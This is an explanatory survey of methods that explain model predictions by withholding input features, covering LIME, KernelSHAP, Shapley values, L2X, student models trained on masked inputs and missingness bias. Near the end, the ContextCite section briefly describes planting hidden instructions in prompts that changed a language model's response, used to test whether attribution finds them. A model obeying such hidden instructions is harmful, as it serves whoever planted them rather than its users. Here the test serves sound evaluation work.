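# Explaining a model's predictions by training a second model on inputs with features withheld

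## What it means to explain a prediction by withholding inputs

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a scan, a loan application or a piece of text, into a prediction. A large model uses millions of learned numbers to do this, and nobody can tell from reading them why it made a particular prediction. A common way to look for the reasons is to withhold parts of the input and see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods that do this. They linked the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds what a circumstance contributes by comparing a case that has it with a case that lacks it. Some of these methods train a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions when part of the input is missing.

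The IMDB dataset contains 50,000 film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, with an average length of 231 words. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the label, and it was right for about 90% of the test reviews. It classified a review that calls a film "unrealistic, boring and way too long" as negative, and it wrongly classified a review complaining that Bollywood is a parasite of Hollywood as positive. They introduced a method, L2X, that picks ten words from each review as the basis for the network's classification. When they blanked out all the other words and ran the network again, its classification stayed the same for over 90% of the reviews.

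The *teacher* is the model whose predictions need explaining, here the review classifier. A *feature* is any unit of input that can be withheld, which is a word in this case but could be a patch of pixels or a column in a table. A *mask* is a string with one digit per feature, 1 if the feature is shown and 0 if it is withheld. A ten-word explanation of a 231-word review is a mask with ten ones. The review has about 10^17 such masks, too many to try them all.

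### Subsets and scores

These explanations usually take one of two forms. A subset explanation is a short list of features that suffices for the prediction, like the ten words above. A score explanation gives each feature a number that measures its influence on the output. The simplest score is the teacher's output on the full input minus its output with that feature withheld.

Feature scores and subset explanations can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" whenever a review contains "captivating" or "wonderful", and a review contains both. Withholding either word alone doesn't change the output, so both words score zero, even though the classification depends only on them. A subset explanation would list one of the two words, chosen arbitrarily. More elaborate scores avoid the zeros. The Shapley value, for example, averages a feature's contribution over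 every order of revealing the features, and it would give each word half the credit.

For subsets there is a compact statement of the aim, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, use as their starting point. Find the smallest set of features S for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

Here x is the full input, x_S is the part of it that belongs to S, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label y given the full input. If p stands for the teacher, the right-hand side is simply the teacher's output. The left-hand side takes more work, because an ordinary teacher has no output for half a review. One can define it as an average: take all the inputs that agree with x on the features in S, weight them by how often they occur, and average the teacher's outputs over them. In symbols,

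p(y | x_S) = E[ p(y | X) | X_S = x_S ]

Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 when a review contains a plain "good" and 0.05 when it contains "not good", and one in five reviews with "good" has the "not". If the mask shows only "good", the average prediction is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The word "good" is therefore far from sufficient for a review that contains "not good", where the classifier's own output is 0.05. Adding "not" to the subset brings the average to 0.05 as well.

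On real data, a handful of features rarely satisfies the equation exactly, so the methods use an approximation. L2X fixes the number of features in advance and looks for the best subset of that size. Other methods subtract a penalty for each feature shown. In their image experiments, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest features whose accuracy stayed within 5% of that of a model trained on the full input. The equation does not determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation, so the user has to decide.

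### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. For the Bollywood review, a list of the reviewer's complaints would look sensible, but it would not explain why the classifier's output was "positive".

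Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but not faithful to the model. It highlights random content words when the model's prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting doesn't show which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

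Chen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten words that L2X selected from each review. The workers' guesses at the sentiment matched the classifier's output for 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% reported for people who had the whole review. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this is evidence of plausibility. The result is equally consistent with a classifier that relies on those ten words and with a selector that is good at finding words people recognise as praise or complaint.

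Faithfulness matters because people use explanations to learn what a model actually relies on. A developer who suspects that a model relies on some accident of its training data needs to see that accident, however odd it looks. The stakes are higher in an audit or a court. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the actual basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. In medicine, a radiologist would want to know whether a classifier for enlarged hearts used the outline of the heart or something else in the X-ray. Scientists who hope to learn from a model that predicts well would gain little from explanations selected for plausibility, because these would tend to repeat what the scientists already believe.

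Perfect faithfulness is probably unrealistic. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model computes, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and to stop treating one counterexample as a refutation.

### Why rerunning the teacher on masked inputs is not enough

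The obvious procedure is to mask some features and run the teacher again. LIME and KernelSHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, do this. According to *The Query Channel* (2026), they draw many random masks for one input, replace the withheld features with a baseline such as zero or the dataset's average, and fit a simple model to the teacher's outputs. But the teacher's training data contained no reviews full of blanks or photographs full of black squares, so its output on such an input may be a response to the masking itself.

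In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of a photograph that a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, had correctly labelled as a flatworm. The label changed to classes such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", whether the patches covered the most important regions, the least important or random ones. A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Across many images, the classifier's outputs shifted towards a few such classes, including "maze" and "carton", and once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to its content.

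The damage also affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same classifier with eight different colours for the withheld patches, and the lists of important patches agreed with one another little more than random lists would. They also ran the usual check on an explanation, removing the patches it ranks highest and counting how often the classification changes. LIME's explanations did about as well as random ones.

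The same effect is more serious with medical images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Masking irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. The skew towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

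One reply is that if withholding features changed the output, those features mattered to this model, however strange the resulting input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this for a single trained model, but object that people take an explanation to show what the model has learned from data. They imagine a classifier for the sentiment of single words, where withholding the word means replacing it with a placeholder that never occurred in training. Every importance score then compares the output for the real word with the output for the placeholder. The placeholder's output comes from the random initial weights and from settings that the designers chose for other reasons, rather than from data. The method of withholding words also matters. On one sentiment dataset, setting their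 vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder did.

Masked inputs can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Input reduction* removes the least important words from a text one by one for as long as the prediction stays the same. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) reports that models keep their original predictions on the shortened texts, while people's accuracy on them falls. The remaining fragment passes a sufficiency test that only reruns the teacher, but the full prediction may not have depended on it, since the teacher may just be overconfident on such fragments.

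Several repairs leave the procedure mostly unchanged. Hase and colleagues trained the teacher on masked copies of its training examples, which improved its accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. This suits people who own the teacher and are willing to replace it, but their explanations then describe the replacement. Jain and colleagues found that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, can leave patches out and still make mostly sensible predictions, but this depends on the architecture. Sridhar and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and fitted a linear correction to its output scores, so that the corrected output on a masked input would match the teacher's prediction on the intact one. Retraining left less bias than the correction on the brain scans, but the correction often did better elsewhere.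 However, the correction uses only the distorted scores, so it cannot restore information that the teacher's calculation has already lost.

Another approach is to train a separate *student* to reproduce the teacher's output on the full input when given only the masked input. The student is therefore trained on masked inputs, and the teacher is left unchanged. Some methods also train a selector alongside the student. Explaining a new input then takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of runs of the teacher. The drawback is that the explanation relies on a second model instead of coming directly from the teacher. Hase and colleagues make this objection to using a separate model to grade explanations, since its scores may not reflect the behaviour of the model that people wanted to understand.

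### From compressing models to explaining them

Engineers first trained one model on another's outputs to save computing. They ran unlabelled examples through a large, accurate model, called the teacher, and trained a smaller, faster one to match the results, a technique known as *distillation*. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) adapted distillation to audit models. Their teachers were risk scores, often proprietary, of the kind that police, courts and lenders use. They assumed that an auditor could not run the teacher on new cases and had only a table of past cases with the scores and, eventually, the real outcomes.

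One student model was trained on the table to reproduce the risk score, by minimising the average squared difference from it, and another was trained on the same table to predict the real outcome. Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for pairs of features where needed, so a person can plot the curves and compare the two models feature by feature.

Tan and colleagues first tried this where they could check the answer. For New York's stop-and-frisk records, they used a published formula that scores the risk that someone carries a weapon, with three points for a suspicious object and one each for two other circumstances. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and zero for everything else. The Chicago police had released a score for the risk of involvement in a shooting, along with 16 features, and had said that the score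 used only eight of them. The student gave weight to those eight and no others.

COMPAS is a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. A model trained to copy the score rated African Americans as higher risk, and white defendants as lower risk, than the recorded outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues add that those outcomes may reflect historical discrimination, and their test suggested that the data lacked at least one important feature that COMPAS uses. Either could account for some of the difference.

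Recent papers still explain a model by fitting a second model to its outputs. *ReasonX* (2026) trains a decision tree on a neural network's predicted labels and uses the tree to answer questions about the network. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) looks for biases and errors in a language model's medical knowledge by prompting it with many simulated patients and fitting a simpler model to the replies.

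In all of these, the student takes complete inputs and is itself the explanation, so it has to be simple enough for people to read its curves or branches. A student trained on partial inputs can be a neural network as opaque as the teacher, because nobody needs to read it. It estimates p(y | x_S) for whichever features the mask leaves visible. The explanation comes from comparing those estimates to find which few features bring the output close to the teacher's, or how much each feature adds.

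The same procedure can use true labels instead of the teacher's outputs. In that case, p in the equation describes the data, and the result shows which features carry information about the label, regardless of how any particular model uses them. Chen and colleagues trained L2X on the teacher's outputs. Jethani and colleagues point out that p can stand for either, but their algorithm and their tests on synthetic data, handwritten digits and chest X-rays all use true labels. INVASE, a related method they compare against, also uses true labels. Papers in this literature commonly test only the label version and present the method as a way of explaining models.

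The two answers can differ greatly, as they do for the Chicago data. The student that Tan and colleagues trained on real outcomes gave weight to the eight features that the police score left out, including race and sex. Someone who took that student as a description of the score would wrongly conclude that the score used race and sex.

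## Training a student to predict from incomplete inputs

To train a student, a developer needs a collection of inputs and the teacher's output for each one. At every step, the training program picks an input x, draws a mask m independently of x, and removes the features where m has a zero. The student makes a prediction from the remaining features, and the program adjusts the student to reduce the difference between that prediction and the teacher's output on the complete input. The same review comes up many times with different words missing, but the target stays the same. The teacher therefore needs to run only once per input, on the complete input.

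*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a table with three columns, where each row becomes six rows, one for every way of hiding one or two of its values. The target for all six is the teacher's output for the original row. With 20 columns, each row would become more than a million, so the program hides randomly chosen sets of values instead.

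Most models need an input of fixed length, so withheld features must be replaced with some value. Zero is a poor choice if it is also a real value. A student that receives a 0 for a person's savings cannot distinguish a person with no savings from one whose savings were withheld. Jethani and colleagues use a marker that never occurs in the data, and *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) uses −1 for the same purpose. The student can also receive the mask as extra input. Covert and colleagues did both for a dataset on census incomes, and adding the mask brought the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. For handwritten digits, they set withheld pixels to zero, which is also the value of the blank background, so the student needed the mask to distinguish the two.

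The student can be a different type of model from the teacher. In the census experiment, the teacher was a collection of decision trees and the student was a neural network with four hidden layers.

Written out, training looks for the student g that minimises

E_X E_M [ ℓ( g(X ⊙ M, M), f(X) ) ]

Here f is the teacher, X is a random input and M is a random mask. X ⊙ M is the input with its withheld features blanked out, and the loss ℓ measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's.

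### What the best student computes

For two common losses, the student that minimises this objective outputs E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average that defines a prediction from partial input.

The first step separates the masks. Because the program draws the mask independently of the input, the objective equals

Σ_m p(m) E_X [ ℓ( g(X ⊙ m, m), f(X) ) ]

where p(m) is the probability of drawing mask m. Within each term the mask is fixed, and X still ranges over the whole data distribution. The student knows which mask it has received, so it can act as a different function for each one, and doing better on one mask need not make it worse on another. The best student therefore minimises every term separately. This only works for masks with p(m) above zero, since the objective places no demands on the student for a mask that never comes up.

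The second step takes a single mask, which shows the features S, and a single set of visible values x_S. The student has to give the same output, c, for every input that shares those values. With the squared difference as the loss, the average loss over these inputs is

E[ (f(X) − c)² | x_S ] = Var( f(X) | x_S ) + ( E[f(X) | x_S] − c )²

The variance does not depend on c, and the second term is zero when c equals the average. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, −Σ_j f_j log c_j, where f_j and c_j are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class j. Each f_j appears only as a multiplier, so averaging the loss over the inputs replaces f_j with its average. The result is smallest when the student's probabilities equal those averages. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability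 distributions are. It differs from cross-entropy by an amount that the student cannot change, so it has the same optimum.

In the earlier example of "good" and "not good", when a mask shows only "good", the student's target is 0.95 four times out of five and 0.05 the rest of the time, for the negated reviews. If the student always outputs 0.95, its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162. If it outputs the average target, 0.77, the error falls to its minimum, 0.8 × 0.18² + 0.2 × 0.72² = 0.130. Training cannot remove the remaining error, because it comes from the hidden word. Average absolute error is lowest at the median, so a student trained to minimize that instead would output 0.95, the same output as if there were no negated reviews.

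The first step of the proof requires the mask to be independent of the input. If the mask depended on the input, the inputs that arrive with mask m would no longer be a fair sample of the data, and the best student would output E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, M = m] instead. Suppose the program showed "good" on its own only for reviews containing "not good". The student would learn to answer 0.05 whenever it saw "good" alone, although the visible word is the same as before. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X violates independence because its selector reads the input before choosing the mask. A later section covers the consequences.

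### How the student compares with other ways to withhold features

Training a student is one of several ways to get a prediction from part of an input. Covert and colleagues require all such methods to give the same prediction for any two inputs that share the features shown. Some popular methods fail this requirement because the withheld features can still affect the result. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. When LIME withholds a value in a table, it draws a replacement that differs from the original, which reveals some information about the original.

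One way to withhold a feature with little computation is to replace it with a fixed value, such as zero or the feature's mean, and run the teacher once. Covert and colleagues show that using the mean gives the conditional average if the features are independent of one another and the teacher is linear. Neither condition is likely to hold for the complicated models that people want explained. A fixed value can also make an explanation miss a feature that matters. In a handwritten 4, the empty space at the top distinguishes the digit from a 9. If zeros replace the withheld pixels, withholding that space changes nothing because its pixels were already zero, so the explanation assigns it no importance.

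Random draws avoid this problem. The program can draw each withheld feature separately from its values across the dataset, or copy all the withheld features from another row, and then average the teacher's outputs over many draws. Covert and colleagues used 512 draws per mask for the census data and the digits. Copying from a single row keeps the withheld features consistent with one another, but they may still clash with the visible ones. Both methods give the right average only if the withheld features are independent of the visible ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that dependence between features is common in observational data and biases the estimates.

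Frye and colleagues measured how much damage this can do by building a dataset of 10,000 rows and 20 features for which they knew the right explanation. In 99% of the rows, all 20 values were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five values were close to one of these numbers and the remaining fifteen to the other. They trained a detector that identified every outlier correctly, then calculated Shapley values for its outputs. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five highest scores. When they copied values for the withheld features from random rows, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest level of noise and two thirds at the highest. Far fewer were wrong when they drew those values conditionally on the visible features. Copying created new outliers, because filling the gaps in a row of zeros with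 values from a row of ones produces the kind of mixture that the detector flags.

Frye and colleagues had written the rules that generated those rows, so they knew the conditional distribution. With real data, researchers have to estimate it. The most direct way is to collect the rows that match the visible features and average the teacher's outputs over them. This works for a few yes-or-no columns, but with many columns or continuous measurements there may be no matching rows. Assuming a standard distribution, such as a multivariate normal, removes the need for matching rows, but the estimates are only as accurate as the assumption. A generative model can learn to fill in the missing features from the visible ones, but it has to be trained, and each mask still requires several completions and several runs of the teacher.

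A trained student estimates the average in one pass, without generating completions. In Frye and colleagues' experiments, it needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model to reach the same precision. However, a student works for only one teacher, whereas a generative model depends only on the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) suggests that a good generative model of a popular dataset could serve everyone who trains predictors on it. The review describes students and generative models as the most promising options, and notes that both require fitting another deep model.

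Frye and colleagues compared three of these methods on four datasets. They measured the average squared difference between each method's estimate from partial input and the teacher's output on the full input.

| Dataset | Copying from random rows | Generative model | Student | Averaging matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
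| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

None of these errors could reach zero, for the same reason that the best student in the "good" example still had an error of 0.130. The drug data had only ten features, all yes-or-no, so Frye and colleagues could average matching rows to find the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. By the variance formula above, any error beyond that minimum is the average squared distance from the true conditional average. This excess was 0.0198 for random rows, 0.0100 for the generative model and 0.0005 for the student.

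The student came first, as expected, because it was trained to minimise this measure. The comparison is still fair because the measure is lowest at the conditional average, which all three methods were trying to estimate. The student also had the lowest error of the three on the other datasets, but the lowest achievable error there is unknown, so we can't tell from the table how close it came to that minimum. The student's error also varied less over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 or 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the generative model.

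This approach aims to estimate the conditional average. Covert and colleagues note that this average can make a feature look important even if the teacher never uses it, and that people who want to know how the teacher works may prefer a different way of removing features.

### Which masks to train on

In theory, any mask distribution works if it gives every mask a nonzero probability, but the choice matters when the student has limited capacity. Such a student will make its largest errors on masks that rarely appear in training, because those errors add least to the training loss.

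Jethani and colleagues show the student each feature with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Every mask is therefore equally likely, and most masks show about half the features. With 20 features, nearly three quarters of the 1,048,576 masks show between 8 and 12, and only 211, or 0.02%, show two or fewer. But a user who wants a short explanation will ask the student to predict from only a few features.

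Covert and colleagues instead draw the number of visible features first, with every number from zero to all of them equally likely, and then choose that many features at random. With 20 features there are 21 possible numbers, so 3/21 of masks, about 14%, have two or fewer visible features. In a million training steps, a particular pair of features would appear on its own about 250 times, compared with once under the coin-flip scheme. The share of masks with 8 to 12 visible features falls from 74% to 24%, and any particular set of ten appears a little less than a third as often.

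The gap widens as inputs grow. If each word of a 231-word film review has an even chance of being visible, fewer than one mask in 10^52 shows exactly ten words, the number L2X selects. Such masks have a probability above zero, so the proof covers them, but no student will ever train on one. Its output for a ten-word mask is extrapolated from masks with about 115 visible words. If the number of visible words is instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 231, about 4.7% of masks show ten words or fewer.

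Frye and colleagues took their mask distribution from the formula for the Shapley value. The formula measures what a feature adds to each subset S of the other features and weights that subset by |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where n is the total number of features. There are (n − 1)! / (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!) subsets of size |S|, so their weights add up to 1/n, and every size from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely. This is almost the scheme that Covert and colleagues use, except that it never draws the complete input, for which the teacher's output is already available.

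The best distribution of masks depends on what the student is for. Shapley values draw on subsets of all sizes, so uniform sizes suit them well. Someone who only wants ten-word explanations could concentrate the training on masks of roughly that size. The masks must still be independent of the input, but the proof doesn't require them to be evenly spread.

### Checking the student before using it

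The proof assumes a student with unlimited data and capacity. A real student can estimate E[f(X) | x_S] incorrectly, and the explanations won't show the error because a wrong estimate looks no different from a correct one. Covert et al. and Jethani et al. both recognize that real training may not reach the optimum.

Some of the student's correct outputs are known in advance. When no features are withheld, the student should reproduce the teacher's output. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath ran a similar check, confirming that their student performed as well as the original model on complete inputs. When all features are withheld, the student should output the teacher's average over the dataset. For any fixed mask, the student's outputs over many inputs should also have this average, because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. These checks can detect errors but cannot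 prove that the student is accurate, since a student that ignored its input and always output the overall average would pass the last two.

A stronger test compares the student with separate models, each trained on one fixed subset of features. Each separate model's task is easier because its mask never changes. However, the number of models needed to cover every subset doubles with each added feature.

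Jethani and colleagues ran the full comparison on three synthetic datasets with 11 features each. For each dataset, they trained a separate model on each of the 2,048 subsets of features. They tested EVAL-X, the model they use to score explanations, which is trained like a student except that it learns from true labels and coin-flip masks. They measured how well EVAL-X and the separate models could predict the label from the features that four explanation methods had selected. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

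EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate models every time. The gap was at most 0.005 on two of the datasets and ranged from 0.011 to 0.027 on the third. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the difference is small and that the trend among the methods stays the same. This is true for first place, which their own method, REAL-X, took on all three datasets by either measure. But on the third dataset, EVAL-X scored L2X above INVASE, at 0.742 to 0.740, while the separate models scored INVASE higher, at 0.767 to 0.759. When two explanation methods are that close, the student's error can decide which one looks better. These were also small problems, with 10,000 training examples for 11 features, so the result provides little evidence of how well a student would do on images or long texts.

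Covert and colleagues made a similar comparison on the census data, which has 12 features. They calculated explanations for 256 people using several ways of withholding features, and checked how closely each set matched the explanations from separate models. The student's explanations were the closest on average, but they had more outliers than those from random draws, so the student occasionally made large errors. These errors matter because people usually read explanations one at a time, and a good average doesn't help a loan applicant who receives a bad explanation.

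Separate models are also an imperfect standard for judging the student. In the approach that Covert and colleagues describe, the separate models learn from the true labels, while the student learns from the teacher. Their predictions should agree only if the teacher and the separate models all predict as well as their inputs allow. If the teacher has a systematic error, a good student will reproduce it and the separate models will not, so the student will look worse than it is. Fitting the separate models to the teacher's outputs removes this difference. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes this version as a standalone method. If there are too many features to train a model for every subset, a developer can still train a few dozen on the subsets that the explanations use most.

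It also helps to plot the student's error against the number of features shown, since an overall average can hide poor performance when few are shown. Even a perfect student has a larger error with fewer features, because the hidden ones leave more of the teacher's output undetermined. A high error at two features could therefore mean that the student predicts poorly from small subsets or that two features carry little information about the output. To tell which, one can train a separate model on a few of the two-feature subsets. If its error is much lower than the student's on the same subsets, the student is predicting poorly from them.

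Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath found signs of such uneven errors in students they had trained on medical data. They ranked the features of each input by importance, showed the student a growing share of the top-ranked ones, and plotted the probability it assigned to the true label. If the ranking does not use the true label, a student that estimates the probabilities correctly cannot do better on average with some of the features than with all of them. Yet on photographs of the retina and on hospital discharge summaries, the curve for one such ranking rose slightly above the level for the complete input. They take the height of the rise as an indication of how much the student's accuracy varies with the number of features. They suggest that this may happen because masks that show fewer features are easier to learn from. The coin-flip scheme would favour the opposite pattern, since it so rarely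 produces masks that show few features. A developer who finds that pattern can draw more of these masks and retrain the student.

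## Fitting a small student to a single prediction

The students in the last section learn from a whole dataset and then work on any input. An older approach fits a new student to each prediction that needs explaining. This student's only input is the mask, which for a film review of 231 words is a list of 231 zeros and ones marking each word as hidden or visible. From the mask, it predicts what the teacher would output if given only the visible words. Because it only has to work for one review, it can be very simple, often just an intercept plus one coefficient for each visible word, and these coefficients serve as the explanation.

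The small student is trained on the teacher's outputs for masked copies of a single input, so it also learns any distortions that the masking causes. To avoid these distortions, the outputs can come from another student that was trained on masked inputs. In both cases, the small student approximates a function v, where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible.

### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It first divides the input into recognisable parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels. To make one training example, the program picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. It removes the other words, or greys out the other patches, and runs the teacher on the result. It records which parts it kept and the probability that the teacher gives to the class being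 explained. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 examples per prediction when they timed the method.

The program then gives each example a weight that depends on how close the masked copy z is to the original input x:

π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. For text, D is the cosine distance, which equals 1 − √(share of words kept) if no word in the review repeats. A copy that keeps a quarter of the words is at distance 0.5. Its weight is 0.02 if σ is 0.25, but 0.78 if σ is 1. σ therefore determines whether the student mainly fits small edits to the review or also fits short fragments of it.

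Finally, the program fits a linear student g by minimising

Σ π(z) ( f(z) − g(m) )²

where f(z) is the teacher's output and m is the mask. At most K coefficients may differ from zero, so that the explanation stays short. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It then refits the chosen K by least squares.

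Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy alone, but it was visible in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

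They also name two limits. A classifier might label sepia photographs "retro", but no list of patches can explain the label, because every patch is sepia. And if the teacher is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear student will describe it faithfully. *LIMIS*, which proposes a different way of choosing the training examples, reports that on tabular data LIME sometimes did worse than one simple model fitted to the whole dataset. In its synthetic tests, some features only determined which of two formulas applied to the other features, and LIME failed to recover the right formula. LIME's distance measure treats all features alike, so it can count inputs that follow different formulas as neighbours.

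### Weights that give Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For feature i it is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the teacher's output with every feature visible and its output with none visible. A feature that is missing from the input must score zero. And if the teacher changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, no matter which other features are visible, that feature's score must not fall.

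They also proved that LIME's regression returns exactly these values if one removes the limit on the number of coefficients and replaces the closeness weights with

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. This is KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the student to match the output exactly in those two cases. With ten features, a mask that shows one feature has a weight of 0.1, and so does a mask that hides one. A mask that shows five has a weight of only 0.0014. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more of the input disappears.

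Suppose a review consists of the words "not good". The teacher outputs 0.5 when both words are hidden, 0.95 for "good" alone, 0.5 for "not" alone and 0.05 for both. KernelSHAP fixes the intercept at 0.5 and makes the two coefficients add up to 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. The two masks that show a single word have equal weights, so the regression minimises

(φ_good − 0.45)² + φ_not²

The solution is −0.45 for "not" and 0 for "good". The Shapley formula gives the same result, because "good" raises the output by 0.45 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.45 when it is added after "not". Deleting "good" would raise the output from 0.05 to 0.5, but a user could easily take the zero to mean that the word has no effect on the teacher's output.

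With more than a few features, there are too many masks to run the model on all of them. *shapr* (2025), which traces the regression form of Shapley values to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues, describes a software package that draws masks with probabilities proportional to their weights. The package always includes the full and empty masks and can give them a large weight, such as a million, in place of infinity. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that the target is the same if each feature is instead shown with probability 0.5 and the weights are applied in the regression. However, most samples drawn this way have little weight. With 20 features, the masks that show or hide only one or two features carry 45% of the total finite weight but make up only 0.04% of these draws.

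The weights affect the explanation as well as efficiency. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared KernelSHAP's weights with LIME's and found that the two sets of weights divide the credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

### Which sentences in a prompt led to a response

A language model outputs text, but the student needs a number to predict. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability p that the model would generate its original response with some sentences removed from the prompt. It converts p to the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), because the student's weighted sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Each mask keeps each sentence with probability 0.5. The method weights all masks equally and fits the student with the lasso.

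Fitting the student often takes only 32 runs of the language model, even for a prompt with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as there are coefficients. The lasso can work with fewer because most responses depend on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of runs it needs grows roughly as k log d.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for summarising news articles. One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. Another deleted random sets of sentences and compared the rankings of the predicted and actual effects. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting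 one sentence at a time. The sentences it identified also had more influence on the response than those identified by KernelSHAP's weights, especially with few runs.

In a further experiment with a known right answer, the researchers hid instructions in the prompt that changed the model's response. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. Two of the test sets had only about 20 prompts each, but the result is still stronger evidence than a list of sentences that merely looks sensible.

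The scores measure what led to the response, which may differ from what supports it. If the model learned a fact in training, the sentence that states the fact can get a low score. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of others. For example, deleting a sentence about Charlie may make "he" in the next sentence refer to John, who is named in the sentence before the deleted one. Scores for single words were less accurate than scores for sentences, possibly because words depend more on one another.

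### When either of two sentences is enough

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear student will fail when many sentences contain the same information. For example, suppose two sentences each give the date of a meeting, and the model outputs 1 if its input includes at least one of them and 0 otherwise.

When each sentence is masked independently with probability 0.5, the four combinations are equally likely. The best linear student has an intercept of 0.25 and a coefficient of 0.5 for each sentence. It predicts 0.25 with neither sentence visible, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the output is 0.1875, so the student explains two thirds of it.

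The coefficient of 0.5 is the average of two effects. Showing a sentence raises the output by 1 if the other sentence is hidden and by 0 if the other is visible. The prediction of 1.25 is impossible for a probability, which is a sign that the effects do not simply add up. The student also predicts that deleting one sentence from the full prompt would lower the output by 0.5, but the deletion would change nothing. A user can tell from the two-thirds share that the student is missing something, but not what. Using the logit would rescale the outputs without changing this share.

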